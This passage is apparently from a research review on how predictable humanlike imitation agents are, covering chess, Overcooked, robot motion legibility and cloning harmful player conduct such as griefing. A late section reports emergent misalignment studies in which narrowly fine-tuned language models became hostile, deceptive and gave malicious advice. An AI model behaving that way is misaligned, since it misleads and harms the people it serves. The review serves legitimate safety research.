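*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) objects that the usual measure, how often a program's choice matches a person's, ignores the natural variability of human decisions. If 60% of people turn left at a junction, a program that always turns left will agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A perfect imitator will agree only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), because its random choice and the person's will often differ. The measure therefore favours the program that behaves less like people. Maia benefits in the tests because it always gives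 its single most likely move, which should also make it easier to predict than a version that varied its moves as people do.

There is a little evidence on whether Maia remains humanlike in unfamiliar positions. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) put it in a team of programs, which could lead it into positions unlike those in its training. Maia still favoured captures and checks more than Leela did, as people tend to. But it did not share the human reluctance to move pieces backwards, so an observer who expected that reluctance would have been wrong.

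### Cooperation in Overcooked

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and must deliver as many soups as they can. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a simplified version with five kitchens. They trained a model to imitate human players from about 16 recorded games per kitchen, again using recorded actions instead of video. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to cook with this model. For comparison, they trained one agent with copies of itself and another with a varied population of artificial partners.

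Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. Teams with the agent trained with the human clone as its partner scored significantly higher overall. They outscored the other teams in three kitchens and about matched the best of them in the other two.

This result is not evidence that humanlike partners are more predictable, because the winning agent had learned to work with an imitation of a person, not to imitate one. It probably did better mainly because it had more accurate expectations of people, while the self-trained agent expected its partner to behave like a copy of itself. Carroll and colleagues also tested an imitation directly as a partner, but only with a simulated person, and it generally scored between the self-trained agents and the winning one. A team's score also can't show whether the person or the agent was anticipating the other.

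People did learn to anticipate the self-trained agents. In one kitchen, the agents kept carrying soup to the counter by the same route even when a person was in the way, and people worked out that they should move. In another, the agents kept bumping into people until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues present their explanations of such behaviour as speculation, but the episodes fit the junction example. People can learn a machine's rigid habits fairly quickly, but those habits may still make it a bad partner.

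The clones sometimes got stuck repeating an action, so the team made them act at random after three steps in one place. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared clones with the original human recordings and found that the clones did not cover the full range of human play.

Developers can also make an AI partner more predictable without making it more humanlike. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a version of Overcooked in which on-screen arrows show where the AI cook will probably go next. If the arrows are right, the player can anticipate the cook's moves without knowing whether a human would make the same ones.

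### Forecasting the next few actions

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict the actions of human-controlled and scripted characters on a grid. They wrote ten scripts, such as patrolling the walls clockwise or carrying a green block to a corner, and ten participants acted out their own interpretations of the same routines. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of a human player's run and predicted the next five actions. In a separate study, people did the same for the scripted characters.

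The paper shows the forecasters' accuracy in charts, but gives exact figures for a prediction program the team built. The program has a language model write short pieces of code that could explain the moves so far, then gives more weight to those that fit best. Its best version correctly predicted 52% of the scripted characters' actions when looking several steps ahead, and 33% of the actions of people attempting the same routines. Random guessing among the six possible actions would get about 17%.

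The program predicted scripted characters more accurately than human players given the same job. Human forecasters were about as accurate overall as the program, so they probably found the scripts easier too. The comparison isn't exact, because the forecasters saw three example runs first and predicted five steps, while the program predicted up to ten. The forecasters did better than the program when a human player was pursuing a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, but the program did better on some repetitive routines. Knowledge of people may therefore help more with inferring someone's goal than with predicting their next step.

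### False expectations

A partly humanlike agent could be harder to predict than an obvious machine, because people may assume the rest of its behaviour is humanlike too. The best evidence on this comes from language models, which learned mainly from text.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw whether it had answered a different question correctly and could revise their estimate. The team collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task and trained a small model to predict how people's beliefs would change. They used this model to compare people's likely expectations with the actual answers of eight language models.

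For a user who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a user who demanded 99% confidence because mistakes were so serious, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, although the best score was only 0.392. In one example, Llama-2 correctly answered a question about how households save. A person who can answer that question can usually do basic arithmetic, and the correct answer raised people's confidence that Llama-2 could too, but it then got the arithmetic wrong.

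In a small follow-up on chemistry and logic questions, respondents judged answers from people and from language models without being told which were which. Their expectations were more accurate for people, which suggests that their assumptions about which abilities go together fit humans better than models. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

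Vafa and colleagues did not vary how humanlike a model seemed, so they can't show that fluent writing caused the false expectations. The language models they tested are old, and newer ones would make fewer of these mistakes. But people could form similar false expectations of a video-pretrained agent. Someone who watched a clip of VPT making a crafting table might expect it to make them as often as people do, but it rarely made any.

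*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested how well people predict an AI's choices rather than its abilities. Participants made decisions about risk, waiting for money, sharing and strategy, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, with a bonus for accuracy. In every problem, the average prediction was substantially closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. More experience with such systems didn't make predictions more accurate.

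The paper's model of these mistakes can be written as

$$\text{prediction} = \bar{a} + \rho(a_i - \bar{a}) + rb.$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average human choice, $a_i$ is the forecaster's own choice, and $b$ is the difference between the AI's choice and the human average. A perfect forecaster has $\rho = 0$ and $r = 1$. The participants projected their own choices onto the AI, so their $\rho$ was above 0. They also adjusted too little for the AI's difference from people, so their $r$ was below 1.

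This is perhaps the best argument for humanlike agents. People expect machines to choose somewhat as humans do, and that expectation would be right on average for a perfect imitator, because its $b$ is zero. Participants in a second version of the experiment predicted other people's choices much more accurately than GPT-4o's, though they projected their own choices onto people to a similar extent.

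The argument is weaker for an agent that is humanlike most of the time. Observers would get used to $b$ being close to zero and could be badly wrong in the few situations where it was large. He and colleagues also show, in a theoretical model, that making an AI's choices closer to people's can leave users worse off, because they may hand it too many decisions in response. A delivery firm might trust a cloned driver on icy roads after watching it drive well all summer.

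### A test with a video-pretrained agent

There seems to be no published study in which people predict the actions of a video-pretrained agent. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched videos of artificial agents and answered questions about them, but those agents learned by reinforcement, and the questions were about how they learned.

Researchers could test this in Minecraft with people, VPT and a scripted bot as the players. Forecasters would watch 30 seconds of play, then give probabilities for what the player would do in the next 20 seconds, such as chop a tree, enter a house or attack an animal. Predicting the next keypress would be too easy, because VPT often holds the same key down for many steps. The clips should come from scenes in which all three kinds of player have a real choice of actions and enough skill to carry them out.

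A forecast can be wrong because the forecaster misunderstands the agent or because the agent's behavior varies by chance. Minecraft's saved games would help researchers distinguish the two. They could restart VPT 100 times from the moment the clip ended and count what it did. If it chopped the tree in 60 runs, a forecast of 60% would have been accurate, even though VPT did something else in the other 40. For the human comparison, many different players would have to continue from the same saved game.

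Each forecaster should make some predictions before seeing anything else the player has done and more after watching 20 clips with their outcomes. If resemblance to humans helps as its supporters hope, forecasters should predict VPT better than the bot at first, especially in unfamiliar scenes, but predict the bot about as well after practice. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 50% accuracy would require about 390 independent forecasts per group. In practice the test would need more, because forecasts by the same person or about the same scene are not independent.

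The scenes should include some in which VPT is likely to act differently from a human, such as the one with the villager standing under leaves. Researchers could tell some forecasters that the player is human, tell others that it is an AI trained on human video, and tell the rest nothing. If the description "trained on human video" made people more confident about the villager's safety but no more accurate, that training would have made the agent more dangerous to rely on.

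## User studies of robots that move as people do

People working beside a robot arm may need to know both how it will move and what it is moving towards. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, treated these as separate problems. Predictability matters when the observer already knows the robot's goal, and legibility matters when they have to work it out. Their experiments supported the idea that the two can conflict, so the goal of a robot that moves just as people expect may be harder to work out.

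### Reaching for one of two cups

Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart, and a robot hand that starts 50 cm in front of the point midway between them has to fetch the right-hand cup. People generally expect others not to waste effort, so the predictable path is a straight line to the cup. But for the first few centimetres, that line is almost the same as the line to the left-hand cup. If the hand first swings out to the right, it travels further, but an observer can tell sooner which cup it will take.

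Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, turned this into a calculation. Their model observer assumes that the robot avoids unnecessary cost. When the hand has moved from $S$ to $Q$ along the path $\xi$, the observer gives each possible goal $G$ the probability

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G).$$

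$C$ is the cost of the path so far, $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest possible cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$, and $P(G)$ is the goal's probability before the robot moves. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the observer gives to the true goal at time $t$. The legibility score $L$ of a movement that lasts until time $T$ is the weighted average

$$L = \frac{\int_0^T f(t)\,p_t\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt},$$

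where $f(t)$ gives more weight to the start, because almost any path makes the goal obvious by the end.

In the two-cup example, suppose the cost is one unit per 10 cm and both cups are equally likely at first. The robot studies based cost on squared speed, but distance makes the arithmetic easier. On the straight path, the right-hand cup has a probability of 53% when the hand is a quarter of the way to the cups and 59% when it is halfway. If the hand instead heads for a point 15 cm to the right of centre at the halfway mark, these probabilities rise to 59% and 73%. The detour makes the path only about 7% longer.

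In this model, swinging even wider would make the goal clearer still at the halfway mark. Dragan and Srinivasa limited how much a path could depart from the expected one and tested the results on novice users. Exaggeration within the limit made the robot's goal significantly easier to read, but movement beyond it confused users and made them less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

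### Filling tea orders with a robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether legible movement helps people working with a robot. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant collected ingredients from bins of the matching colour. Participants could start as soon as they knew which cup the robot was reaching for.

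Each participant worked with predictable, legible and "functional" motion. Functional motion reaches the goal without collisions, but may twist and turn on the way. Movements of all three types took the same time. The main test was the third order, in which the cups stood close together.

Participants identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster with it. Legible motion made no difference when the cups were far apart. Participants did not finish the order significantly sooner with legible motion ($p = 0.27$), partly because some looked back at the robot to check their guess. Twelve participants preferred legible motion overall. Functional motion did worst, but the researchers deliberately used the least legible of a small set of functional paths, so the study probably makes functional planning look worse than it usually is.

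Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable. Some called it direct or efficient, and some said the predictable motion had first gone towards the wrong cup, although it had not. In an online follow-up, 16 people imagined how the robot would move before watching both versions, and in about 70% of their choices they picked the predictable one as closer to what they had expected. The reported $p$-value of 0.025 would fit 22 choices out of 32, so each person may have chosen twice. If so, the evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because two choices by the same person are not independent.

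People's answers about whether a robot moved as they expected may therefore reflect how easy the robot was to work with. People can also see intentions in movement that has none. The functional paths came from a planner that samples positions at random, yet participants said the robot seemed to be searching, had its own agenda or had "tricked me".

None of the three kinds of motion copied human movement. The predictable motion came from minimising squared speed, and participants had practised with it beforehand, which helped set their expectations. The study supports designing a robot's movement around what an observer will infer from it. A robot trained on human video would get that benefit only if the people in the video moved in ways that others could easily interpret.

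### Handing things over

In a handover, the receiver needs to know where the object will arrive and when to take hold of it. A human hand usually speeds up and slows down smoothly as it reaches. People might find it easier to time their own reach to a robot arm that did the same, since they have practiced this with other people all their lives. An arm that moved at a constant speed and then stopped abruptly would give less warning of when it was about to stop.

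A fair test of this idea would use the same path, object and total time for both speed profiles. Otherwise, an arm might do better because it was slower or took a more direct path, and researchers could mistake this for a benefit of moving like a person.

*Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015) found that teamwork and worker satisfaction improved when a robot adjusted its motion to the person working beside it. A robot can keep out of someone's way without moving like a person. Conversely, a robot that had learned from videos of people working alone could reach just as a person does and still put its arm where a colleague was about to put theirs, because nobody in the videos had to make room for anyone else.

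### What ordinary demonstrations teach

People who demonstrate a task are usually trying to get it done, not to show an onlooker what they are reaching for, so a robot that copies them faithfully should be about as legible as they were. *Legibility Diffuser* (Bronars, Cheng and Xu) provides some evidence on this, though its demonstrations came from people operating a robot remotely, not from video of people using their own hands. The table gives the legibility scores.

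| Task | Demonstrations | Plain imitation | Legibility Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for a block, real robot | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Reach for a block, simulated | 0.45 | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| Kitchen, easy | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Kitchen, medium | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Kitchen, hard | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

For the block tasks, the score is the sum of the hand's distances from the wrong block over time, with more weight on early steps, rescaled so that the lowest and highest scores among the demonstrations are 0 and 1. In the kitchen, the score depends on how soon the robot handles the one object that distinguishes its goal from another. Plain imitation scored close to the demonstrations in four of the five tasks. The exception was the simulated block task, which shows that imitation doesn't always reproduce the average of its data.

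Legibility Diffuser makes a robot favour the more legible demonstrations without anyone labelling them. It uses a diffusion policy, which starts with random numbers in place of a short sequence of actions and repeatedly removes the "noise" that a network predicts. At each step, the network predicts the noise for the true goal $g^*$, for the wrong goal $g^-$ and for no goal at all. The method combines these as

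$$\bar{\epsilon} = (1 + w)\,\epsilon(g^*) - \alpha w\,\epsilon(g^-) - (1 - \alpha)w\,\epsilon(\varnothing).$$

A larger $w$ pushes the actions further from those that would also suit the wrong goal. $\alpha$, usually set to 0.9, controls how much of the push is away from that goal in particular. The push weakens as the movement goes on. Without this decay, a strong push often drove the arm into positions unlike any in the demonstrations, from which it could not recover.

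The method still depends on what the demonstrators did. In the medium and hard kitchen tasks, it fell well short of a robot that went straight to the distinguishing object (0.78 and 0.73), because the demonstrations lacked examples of people doing that. It also requires knowing which wrong goal an observer might suspect, which is easy with two blocks but harder on a crowded table.

Exaggerated movement also takes more time and energy. Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, rebuilt Legibility Diffuser and tested it on a wheeled robot with two possible destinations. When the destinations were easy to confuse, it scored 0.85 on a scaled measure of distance from the wrong one, compared with 0.42 for plain imitation. But its efficiency score fell from 0.77 to 0.02. Their own method exaggerates only if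 another goal lies within an ellipse around the robot's route, and otherwise takes the efficient path. In the confusing scenes, it scored 0.64 for distance from the wrong goal and 0.47 for efficiency. They generated the demonstrations by computer, so these results can't show how legibly people move.

Both teams calculated legibility with formulas and left user studies to future work. This gap is serious because their formulas give higher scores for distance from the wrong goal, even where a human observer might become confused. Legibility Diffuser's score of 1.14 in the simulated block task could mean that the arm's motion was exceptionally clear or that it had begun to look odd.

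*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) also shows that legibility can be adjusted. Its policy takes a desired legibility score as an input. At high scores it matches Legibility Diffuser on calculated legibility, and at low scores it moves so that its goal is ambiguous. Someone who knew only that such a robot had learned from demonstrations couldn't tell which kind of movement to expect.

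### Robots trained on human video

Video of people using their hands is far easier to collect than recordings of robots. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used such video to improve π0.5, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. They added 14 hours of video from people wearing cameras on their heads and wrists, mixed equally with robot recordings of similar tasks. The model had already been trained on images, text and data from many robots, so it is not a video-pretrained agent.

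Adding human video raised the robot's success at tidying a spice rack from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%, in homes that the robot recordings didn't cover. In another task, the robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human video showed people sorting them by colour. With the video, the share of eggs the robot sorted correctly rose from 57% to 78%. These gains appeared only when the model had first learned from a wide range of robot data.

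Other groups use human video earlier in training and in larger amounts. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that a model trained on over 20,854 hours of first-person video labelled with actions has a prediction error that falls by the same amount each time the data double. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of human video by keeping the robot data fixed and varying the human video from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. Human video supplied three-quarters of the training samples, but the models had already been pretrained on images and text or on general video.

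More human video reduced errors in predicting where the wrist would move by 10% to 20%, depending on the model and robot. It did not consistently improve predictions for wrist rotation or the fingertips. After further training on robot data, the robots also completed more simulated kitchen tasks. Success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the other. With 240 trials per condition, either increase alone could easily be due to chance.

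Yuan and colleagues measured wrist errors against recordings of robots. Their models got better at predicting how a robot would move, but this doesn't establish that they moved more like people. The improvement therefore may not make their motion more legible, even though legibility in the cup example depends entirely on where the hand goes.

### What the robot's body leaves out

Before a robot can learn from a person's hand movements, developers have to decide which robot movements correspond to them. Kareer and colleagues tracked points on the hands and used the palm, middle finger and ring finger to calculate the position and orientation of an imaginary gripper. They treated the movement of the head camera as the movement of the robot's wheeled base. The robot learned to open and close its gripper from robot data alone, because it is hard to judge how open a person's hand is while it holds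 something.

Yuan and colleagues kept more of the hand, describing each wrist and fingertip with nine numbers, for a total of 108 across both hands. Neither method turns movements of the eyes, face, elbows or shoulders into robot movements. Someone waiting for a colleague to pass the sugar may see the colleague glance at the jar and lean towards it before moving a hand. In Kareer and colleagues' version, turning the head to look at the jar could at most show up as movement of the base. An arm bolted to a table couldn't reproduce the lean even if the data included it.

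A robot could copy hesitation, because a pause is part of the wrist's path, but the choice of training footage may exclude it. Kareer and colleagues asked people to repeat set tasks with their hands in view of the camera. Yuan and colleagues cut their recordings into complete actions with a recognisable goal, and found that this gave lower errors than leaving the recordings whole. Seeing a hand start towards one jar, stop and go to another could be useful to an onlooker, but that movement doesn't fit neatly into a clip of a single complete action.

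Copying the pause could also mislead people. Someone might pause over two similar jars because they have forgotten which holds the salt, and a robot trained on the footage might pause in the same place whether or not it was uncertain. A colleague who read the pause as doubt would also read smooth movement as confidence, and might not check the jar.

Kareer and colleagues scored completed tasks, and Yuan and colleagues measured prediction errors and task success. Neither measure shows whether a person could tell what the robot was aiming for early in its movement. The egg-sorting task would be a good way to test this, because the robot has to choose between two cartons, much as in the cup example. Viewers could watch the first half of each movement by robots trained with and without human video, then guess the carton. The researchers would have to hide the eggs' colours, or viewers could guess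 correctly without looking at the arm.

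## Experiments and data on copying harmful conduct

Training footage sometimes shows people behaving harmfully. In online games, some players cheat, and others engage in griefing, which means deliberately spoiling the game for other players, for example by destroying what they built. Behavioural cloning copies these acts like any others, so whether an agent learns them depends first on whether its developers left them in the data.

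### What the filters removed

Baker and colleagues wanted footage that resembled their test environment, single-player survival mode on a computer. They searched for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners". If a video had a title and description, they rejected it when either contained a word from a list that included the names of games consoles, "timelapse", "animation" and "multiplayer".

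Rejecting videos with "multiplayer" in the title or description probably removed a lot of griefing, although that wasn't the purpose. A video called "Day 40 on my friend's server" would still pass, as would any video without a title or description. The classifier that later picked out clean footage would not have caught these either. The workers who labelled its training images recognised survival mode by the health and hunger bars, which also appear on shared servers. Footage of someone burning down a neighbour's house would count as clean if no logo or face camera was in view.

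VPT therefore learned mostly from people playing alone. It also played alone in free play, so its behavior towards other players remains almost untested. Baker and colleagues did not expect VPT to do direct harm, but they named "emulating inappropriate behavior" as a risk to assess as the method improves and spreads to other domains.

Papers on newer datasets describe similar filters. *NitroGen* started with 71,000 hours of video from 818 creators and selected for accurate and meaningful inputs, because an agent trained on the raw footage did nothing too often. *PIG-Nav* (2025) collected over 220,000 videos from about 2,000 games and used an AI model to pick clips suitable for learning to navigate. Instead of agents, two other projects trained world models, which predict how a game will respond to actions. *Matrix-Game* (2025) filtered about 6,000 hours of Minecraft video for picture quality,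 aesthetics and face cameras. *ActSWM* (2026) checked that clips from Grand Theft Auto V and Apex Legends showed actual play, but applied no content filter to replays of Counter-Strike 2.

These criteria select for usable footage, and a clear recording of a griefer meets all of them. A filter for conduct would be harder to write, because running over a pedestrian is an ordinary part of play in Grand Theft Auto, a series about criminals. It is easier for developers who record players directly to ask those players to avoid harmful conduct. *GameHorizon Suite* (2026) shows that direct recording is possible on a fairly large scale, with 5,000 hours of play and real inputs from 21 games.

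### How common cheating and griefing are

*Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (Kim and Tsvetkova, 2020) analysed over 1.1 million matches of PUBG, a shooting game for up to 100 players, from one South Korean server in March 2019. The operator banned 6,161 of the nearly two million players (0.3%) for cheating. Yet about 9% of matches included a cheater, and 60% of players took part in at least one such match that month.

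The relevant figure for a clone is the share of recordings in which the player who made the recording is cheating. If every player recorded every match, Kim and Tsvetkova's data imply that about one recording in 800 would show a cheater's own play, at roughly 86 deaths per match. The true share could be higher, since the operator may have missed many cheaters. It could also be lower in public videos, because cheaters have a reason not to upload recordings of their cheating.

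Some cheating is hard to copy from video. A "wallhack" makes walls transparent, so the cheater can aim at people an honest player can't see. A clone without the wallhack would lack the information to do the same. Griefing is easier to copy because it takes only ordinary keypresses.

A comparable rate for griefing is hard to find, partly because people disagree about what it is. *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (2014) notes that customs differ between games and that griefers may not recognise their own acts as griefing. It also describes "greed playing", in which a player annoys others to win, not for the sake of annoying them. Two people labelling the same clip could easily disagree about which motive the player had.

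*Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network* (2011) found that cheaters were much less interested in single-player-only games than other players were. If griefers are similar, leaving out multiplayer footage would remove a larger share of the misconduct than of the hours.

### How a rate in the footage becomes a rate in the agent

Suppose 1% of recorded hours contain griefing and the agent copies people exactly. If it meets the same mix of situations as the players did, about 100 of every 10,000 hours it plays will contain griefing.

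The number changes if the agent works in different situations. Let $g(c)$ be the chance that an hour of play in context $c$ contains griefing, $p(c)$ the share of the footage from that context, and $q(c)$ the share of the agent's own time spent there. Then

$$\text{rate in footage} = \sum_c p(c)\,g(c), \qquad \text{rate in agent} = \sum_c q(c)\,g(c).$$

If 5% of the footage comes from shared servers and all the griefing happens there, then 20% of the hours on shared servers contain griefing. An agent that plays only on shared servers will grief in about 2,000 of its 10,000 hours, while one that always plays alone will never grief. A developer who tested the agent in single-player worlds would see no griefing, however long the test lasted.

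Real clones copy people least accurately in rare situations, and they could err in either direction. If about one hour of video in 100 contains griefing, and only for a minute, then about one frame in 6,000 shows it. Training would therefore barely penalise a clone that griefed twice as often as people do, or half as often.

Griefing by clones would also be harder to police. If most human griefing comes from a small group of players, a server can ban them. But every copy of a clone has the same policy, so if a server bans one copy for burning down a house, the remaining copies could do the same.

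Filtering reduces griefing but also discards ordinary footage. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the hours with griefing and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. The agent's griefing rate falls from 100 hours in 10,000 to about 11, but about 85% of the discarded footage contains no griefing. A developer with plenty of video can accept that loss. The remaining griefing would probably be the hardest to spot, such as quietly emptying someone else's chest.

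### Learning from mixed demonstrations

Experiments on mixed demonstrations have mostly used simulated robots and recorded actions instead of video, and the "bad" demonstrations are often clumsy rather than harmful. The experiments still show how these demonstrations can affect a policy when they make up half of the data or less.

In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used recordings of experienced and inexperienced people steering a simulated robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. After grasping the nut, policies cloned from the inexperienced operators took 1.95 times as long to finish as policies cloned from the experienced ones. The inexperienced operators themselves took 1.74 times as long as the experienced ones. The policies learned the slow pace along with the task, although moving slowly did not help place the nut.

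With a 25-second limit, a training set from inexperienced operators had to be 1.55 times as large as one from experienced operators to reach the same success rate. If each recording were as useful in a mixture as in its own set, a half-and-half set would have to be 1.22 times as large as the experienced set. It needed to be 13% larger than that, so the effect of the worse data was not proportional to its share. With 100 recordings and a 100-second limit, policies trained on the mixture succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for those trained on the inexperienced set and 57% for those trained on the experienced one.

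Longer recordings can also have more influence because they supply more training samples. The inexperienced operators supplied half the recordings in the mixed set but 66% of the training samples, because they were slower. Similarly, a griefer who uploaded four-hour sessions would influence a clone more than a polite player who uploaded short clips. Sampling each recording equally often would correct this imbalance, but in Guo and colleagues' experiment it did not remove the extra disadvantage of mixing recordings.

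Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, studied something closer to misconduct. Their simulated robots had to move as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit, or reach targets without touching hazards. The training data were 200 unlabelled runs, some that followed the rules and some that broke them. Both kinds earned high rewards. Policies trained by plain cloning on this mixture broke the rules more than a reference policy trained with full information about rewards and violations.

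The repair used another 50 runs that were known to break the rules, without saying at which moment. The method learns to estimate how risky each action is by comparing groups of known bad runs with groups of unlabelled ones. If a fifth of the unlabelled runs are good, a random group of 16 includes at least one good run 97% of the time ($1 - 0.8^{16}$), so its average risk should usually be lower. Each unlabelled run $\tau$ then gets a weight in cloning of

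$$w(\tau) = e^{-\hat{C}(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\hat{C}(\tau)$ is the run's total estimated risk and $\beta$ controls how sharply the weight falls. With $\beta = 1$, a run with a risk of 3 counts only 5% as much as a run with no risk.

On the speed-limit tasks, this brought the policy's violations close to the reference level without reducing its reward. Results were mixed on the three navigation tasks, where the method was safest on one and a rival method followed the rules better on another. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), from the same team, presents another method that infers what is unsafe from examples of bad runs.

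Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, measured the value of labelled bad examples more directly. Their method, ContraDICE, makes the situations and actions of the trained policy, $d$, resemble those in good runs, $d^G$, and differ from those in bad runs, $d^B$:

$$\min_d\; D_{\text{KL}}(d \,\|\, d^G) - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(d \,\|\, d^B).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\alpha$, which is below 1, sets how strongly training pushes the policy away from the bad runs. For most of the simulated tasks, the team had one expert run, ten labelled bad runs and a large unlabelled mixture. The table gives average scores over 18 datasets, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores about 100.

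| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cloning the expert run only | 2.9 |
| Cloning the unlabelled mixture | 26.4 |
| ContraDICE without the labelled bad runs | 78.8 |
| ContraDICE with the labelled bad runs | 94.1 |
| SafeDICE, an earlier method that uses bad runs | 19.5 |
| An older method adapted to use bad runs | 9.2 |

Labels for bad conduct can therefore help a lot, but two of the three methods that used them did worse than plain cloning of the mixture. "Bad" in these data mostly means unskilled, whereas a griefer may play very well. Labels may matter more when the bad conduct is skilled. On the four walking and running tasks, labelled bad runs raised the average score by about 19 points when they came from a half-competent policy and by about 10 when they came from random actions. Scores varied widely between training runs, so this difference is only suggestive.

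Selecting recordings by how well the resulting robot performs would not remove misconduct that helps it succeed. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) prunes recordings based on which of the trained robot's own attempts succeed. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a 38% improvement in success from choosing recordings for their effect on performance, even though people would have rated some of the chosen recordings as lower quality. These methods help make robots competent, but a filter for success could even increase the share of recordings that show theft, because a Minecraft player who steals diamonds gets a diamond pickaxe sooner than one who mines them.

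### Whether narrow bad examples spread

An agent trained on bad examples could also learn more than the particular acts they contain. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned only on writing insecure code also expressed hostility to humans, gave malicious advice and deceived people in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found a similar effect in a model that handles images and text. They fine-tuned it on 1,500 examples of racist answers to questions about photographs of faces, then asked it ordinary questions about other pictures. An AI judge rated three answers to each question from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the researchers kept the highest score. The average of these scores rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on questions with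 pictures, but reached only 41.2 on questions without them, so the bad conduct spread further where the format resembled the training examples.

Gulati and Raval also report a score of 39.1 when only 10% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. They give the same score and margin of error for a model with fewer adjustable weights trained entirely on harmful data, so one of the figures may be a mistake. Further training on harmless examples reduced the misalignment but did not remove it.

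Other results disagree about how stable the effect is. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning based on the model's own ethical assessments restored good behaviour at every stage of misalignment tested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found very quick recovery at first, but traced most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, the model could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. It also found that minor properties of the data strongly influenced whether misalignment appeared. Training a language model on narrow bad examples can clearly cause broader bad behaviour, but the size of the effect in one experiment is a poor predictor of its size in another.

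No similar experiment on a game agent or a robot policy seems to have been published. VPT raided villages after training on house-building footage, but this is not a similar experiment because nobody had chosen the footage for its misconduct.

The language results may not carry over to agents trained on video. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about which acts people consider wrong, which might connect insecure code with malicious advice, and VPT had no such text. Game footage could still connect different kinds of misconduct, because a player who burns down a house may also steal from chests and set traps, and a clone with a long memory tends to go on as the kind of player it started as. The timing of the bad examples may matter too. Researchers on emergent misalignment give concentrated bad examples to a model that already behaves well, while in web video the bad examples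 are scattered through a much larger amount of ordinary play.

Researchers could test whether learning one kind of harmful conduct leads to others by fine-tuning some copies of VPT on recordings of players emptying other people's chests, and other copies on recordings of players emptying their own. The recordings should match in length, scenery and movement, because such details mattered so much in language models. Researchers could then count attacks on villagers, damage to buildings and other harmful acts that appear in neither set. If the copies trained on theft committed more of these acts, the harmful conduct would have spread beyond theft.

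### Reasons to keep some misconduct in the data

Removing every clip of misconduct also removes footage of how other people responded. In a recording of a griefed village, for example, one player sets a fire while others put it out, rebuild or call a moderator. An agent that has seen none of this may not recognise an attack, and cloning gives it no example of a sensible response, so it might ignore the fire and continue with what it was doing.

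This argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by comparing agents trained with and without such footage. The nearest evidence comes from ContraDICE and SafeMIL, which both used labelled bad runs to teach policies what to avoid. The policies learned not to break rules themselves, but neither study tested whether a policy could notice someone else breaking them.

Developers could keep the scenes without teaching the agent to take part. They could include the victims' recordings and leave out the griefer's, or keep the griefer's recording as context but give the griefer's actions no weight in training. Burnwal and colleagues tried something similar, reducing the weight of individual risky actions instead of whole runs, and got about the same safety and reward on the two tasks they checked. Training this way on a griefer's recording would still leave the agent without guidance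 if it were halfway through such an act.

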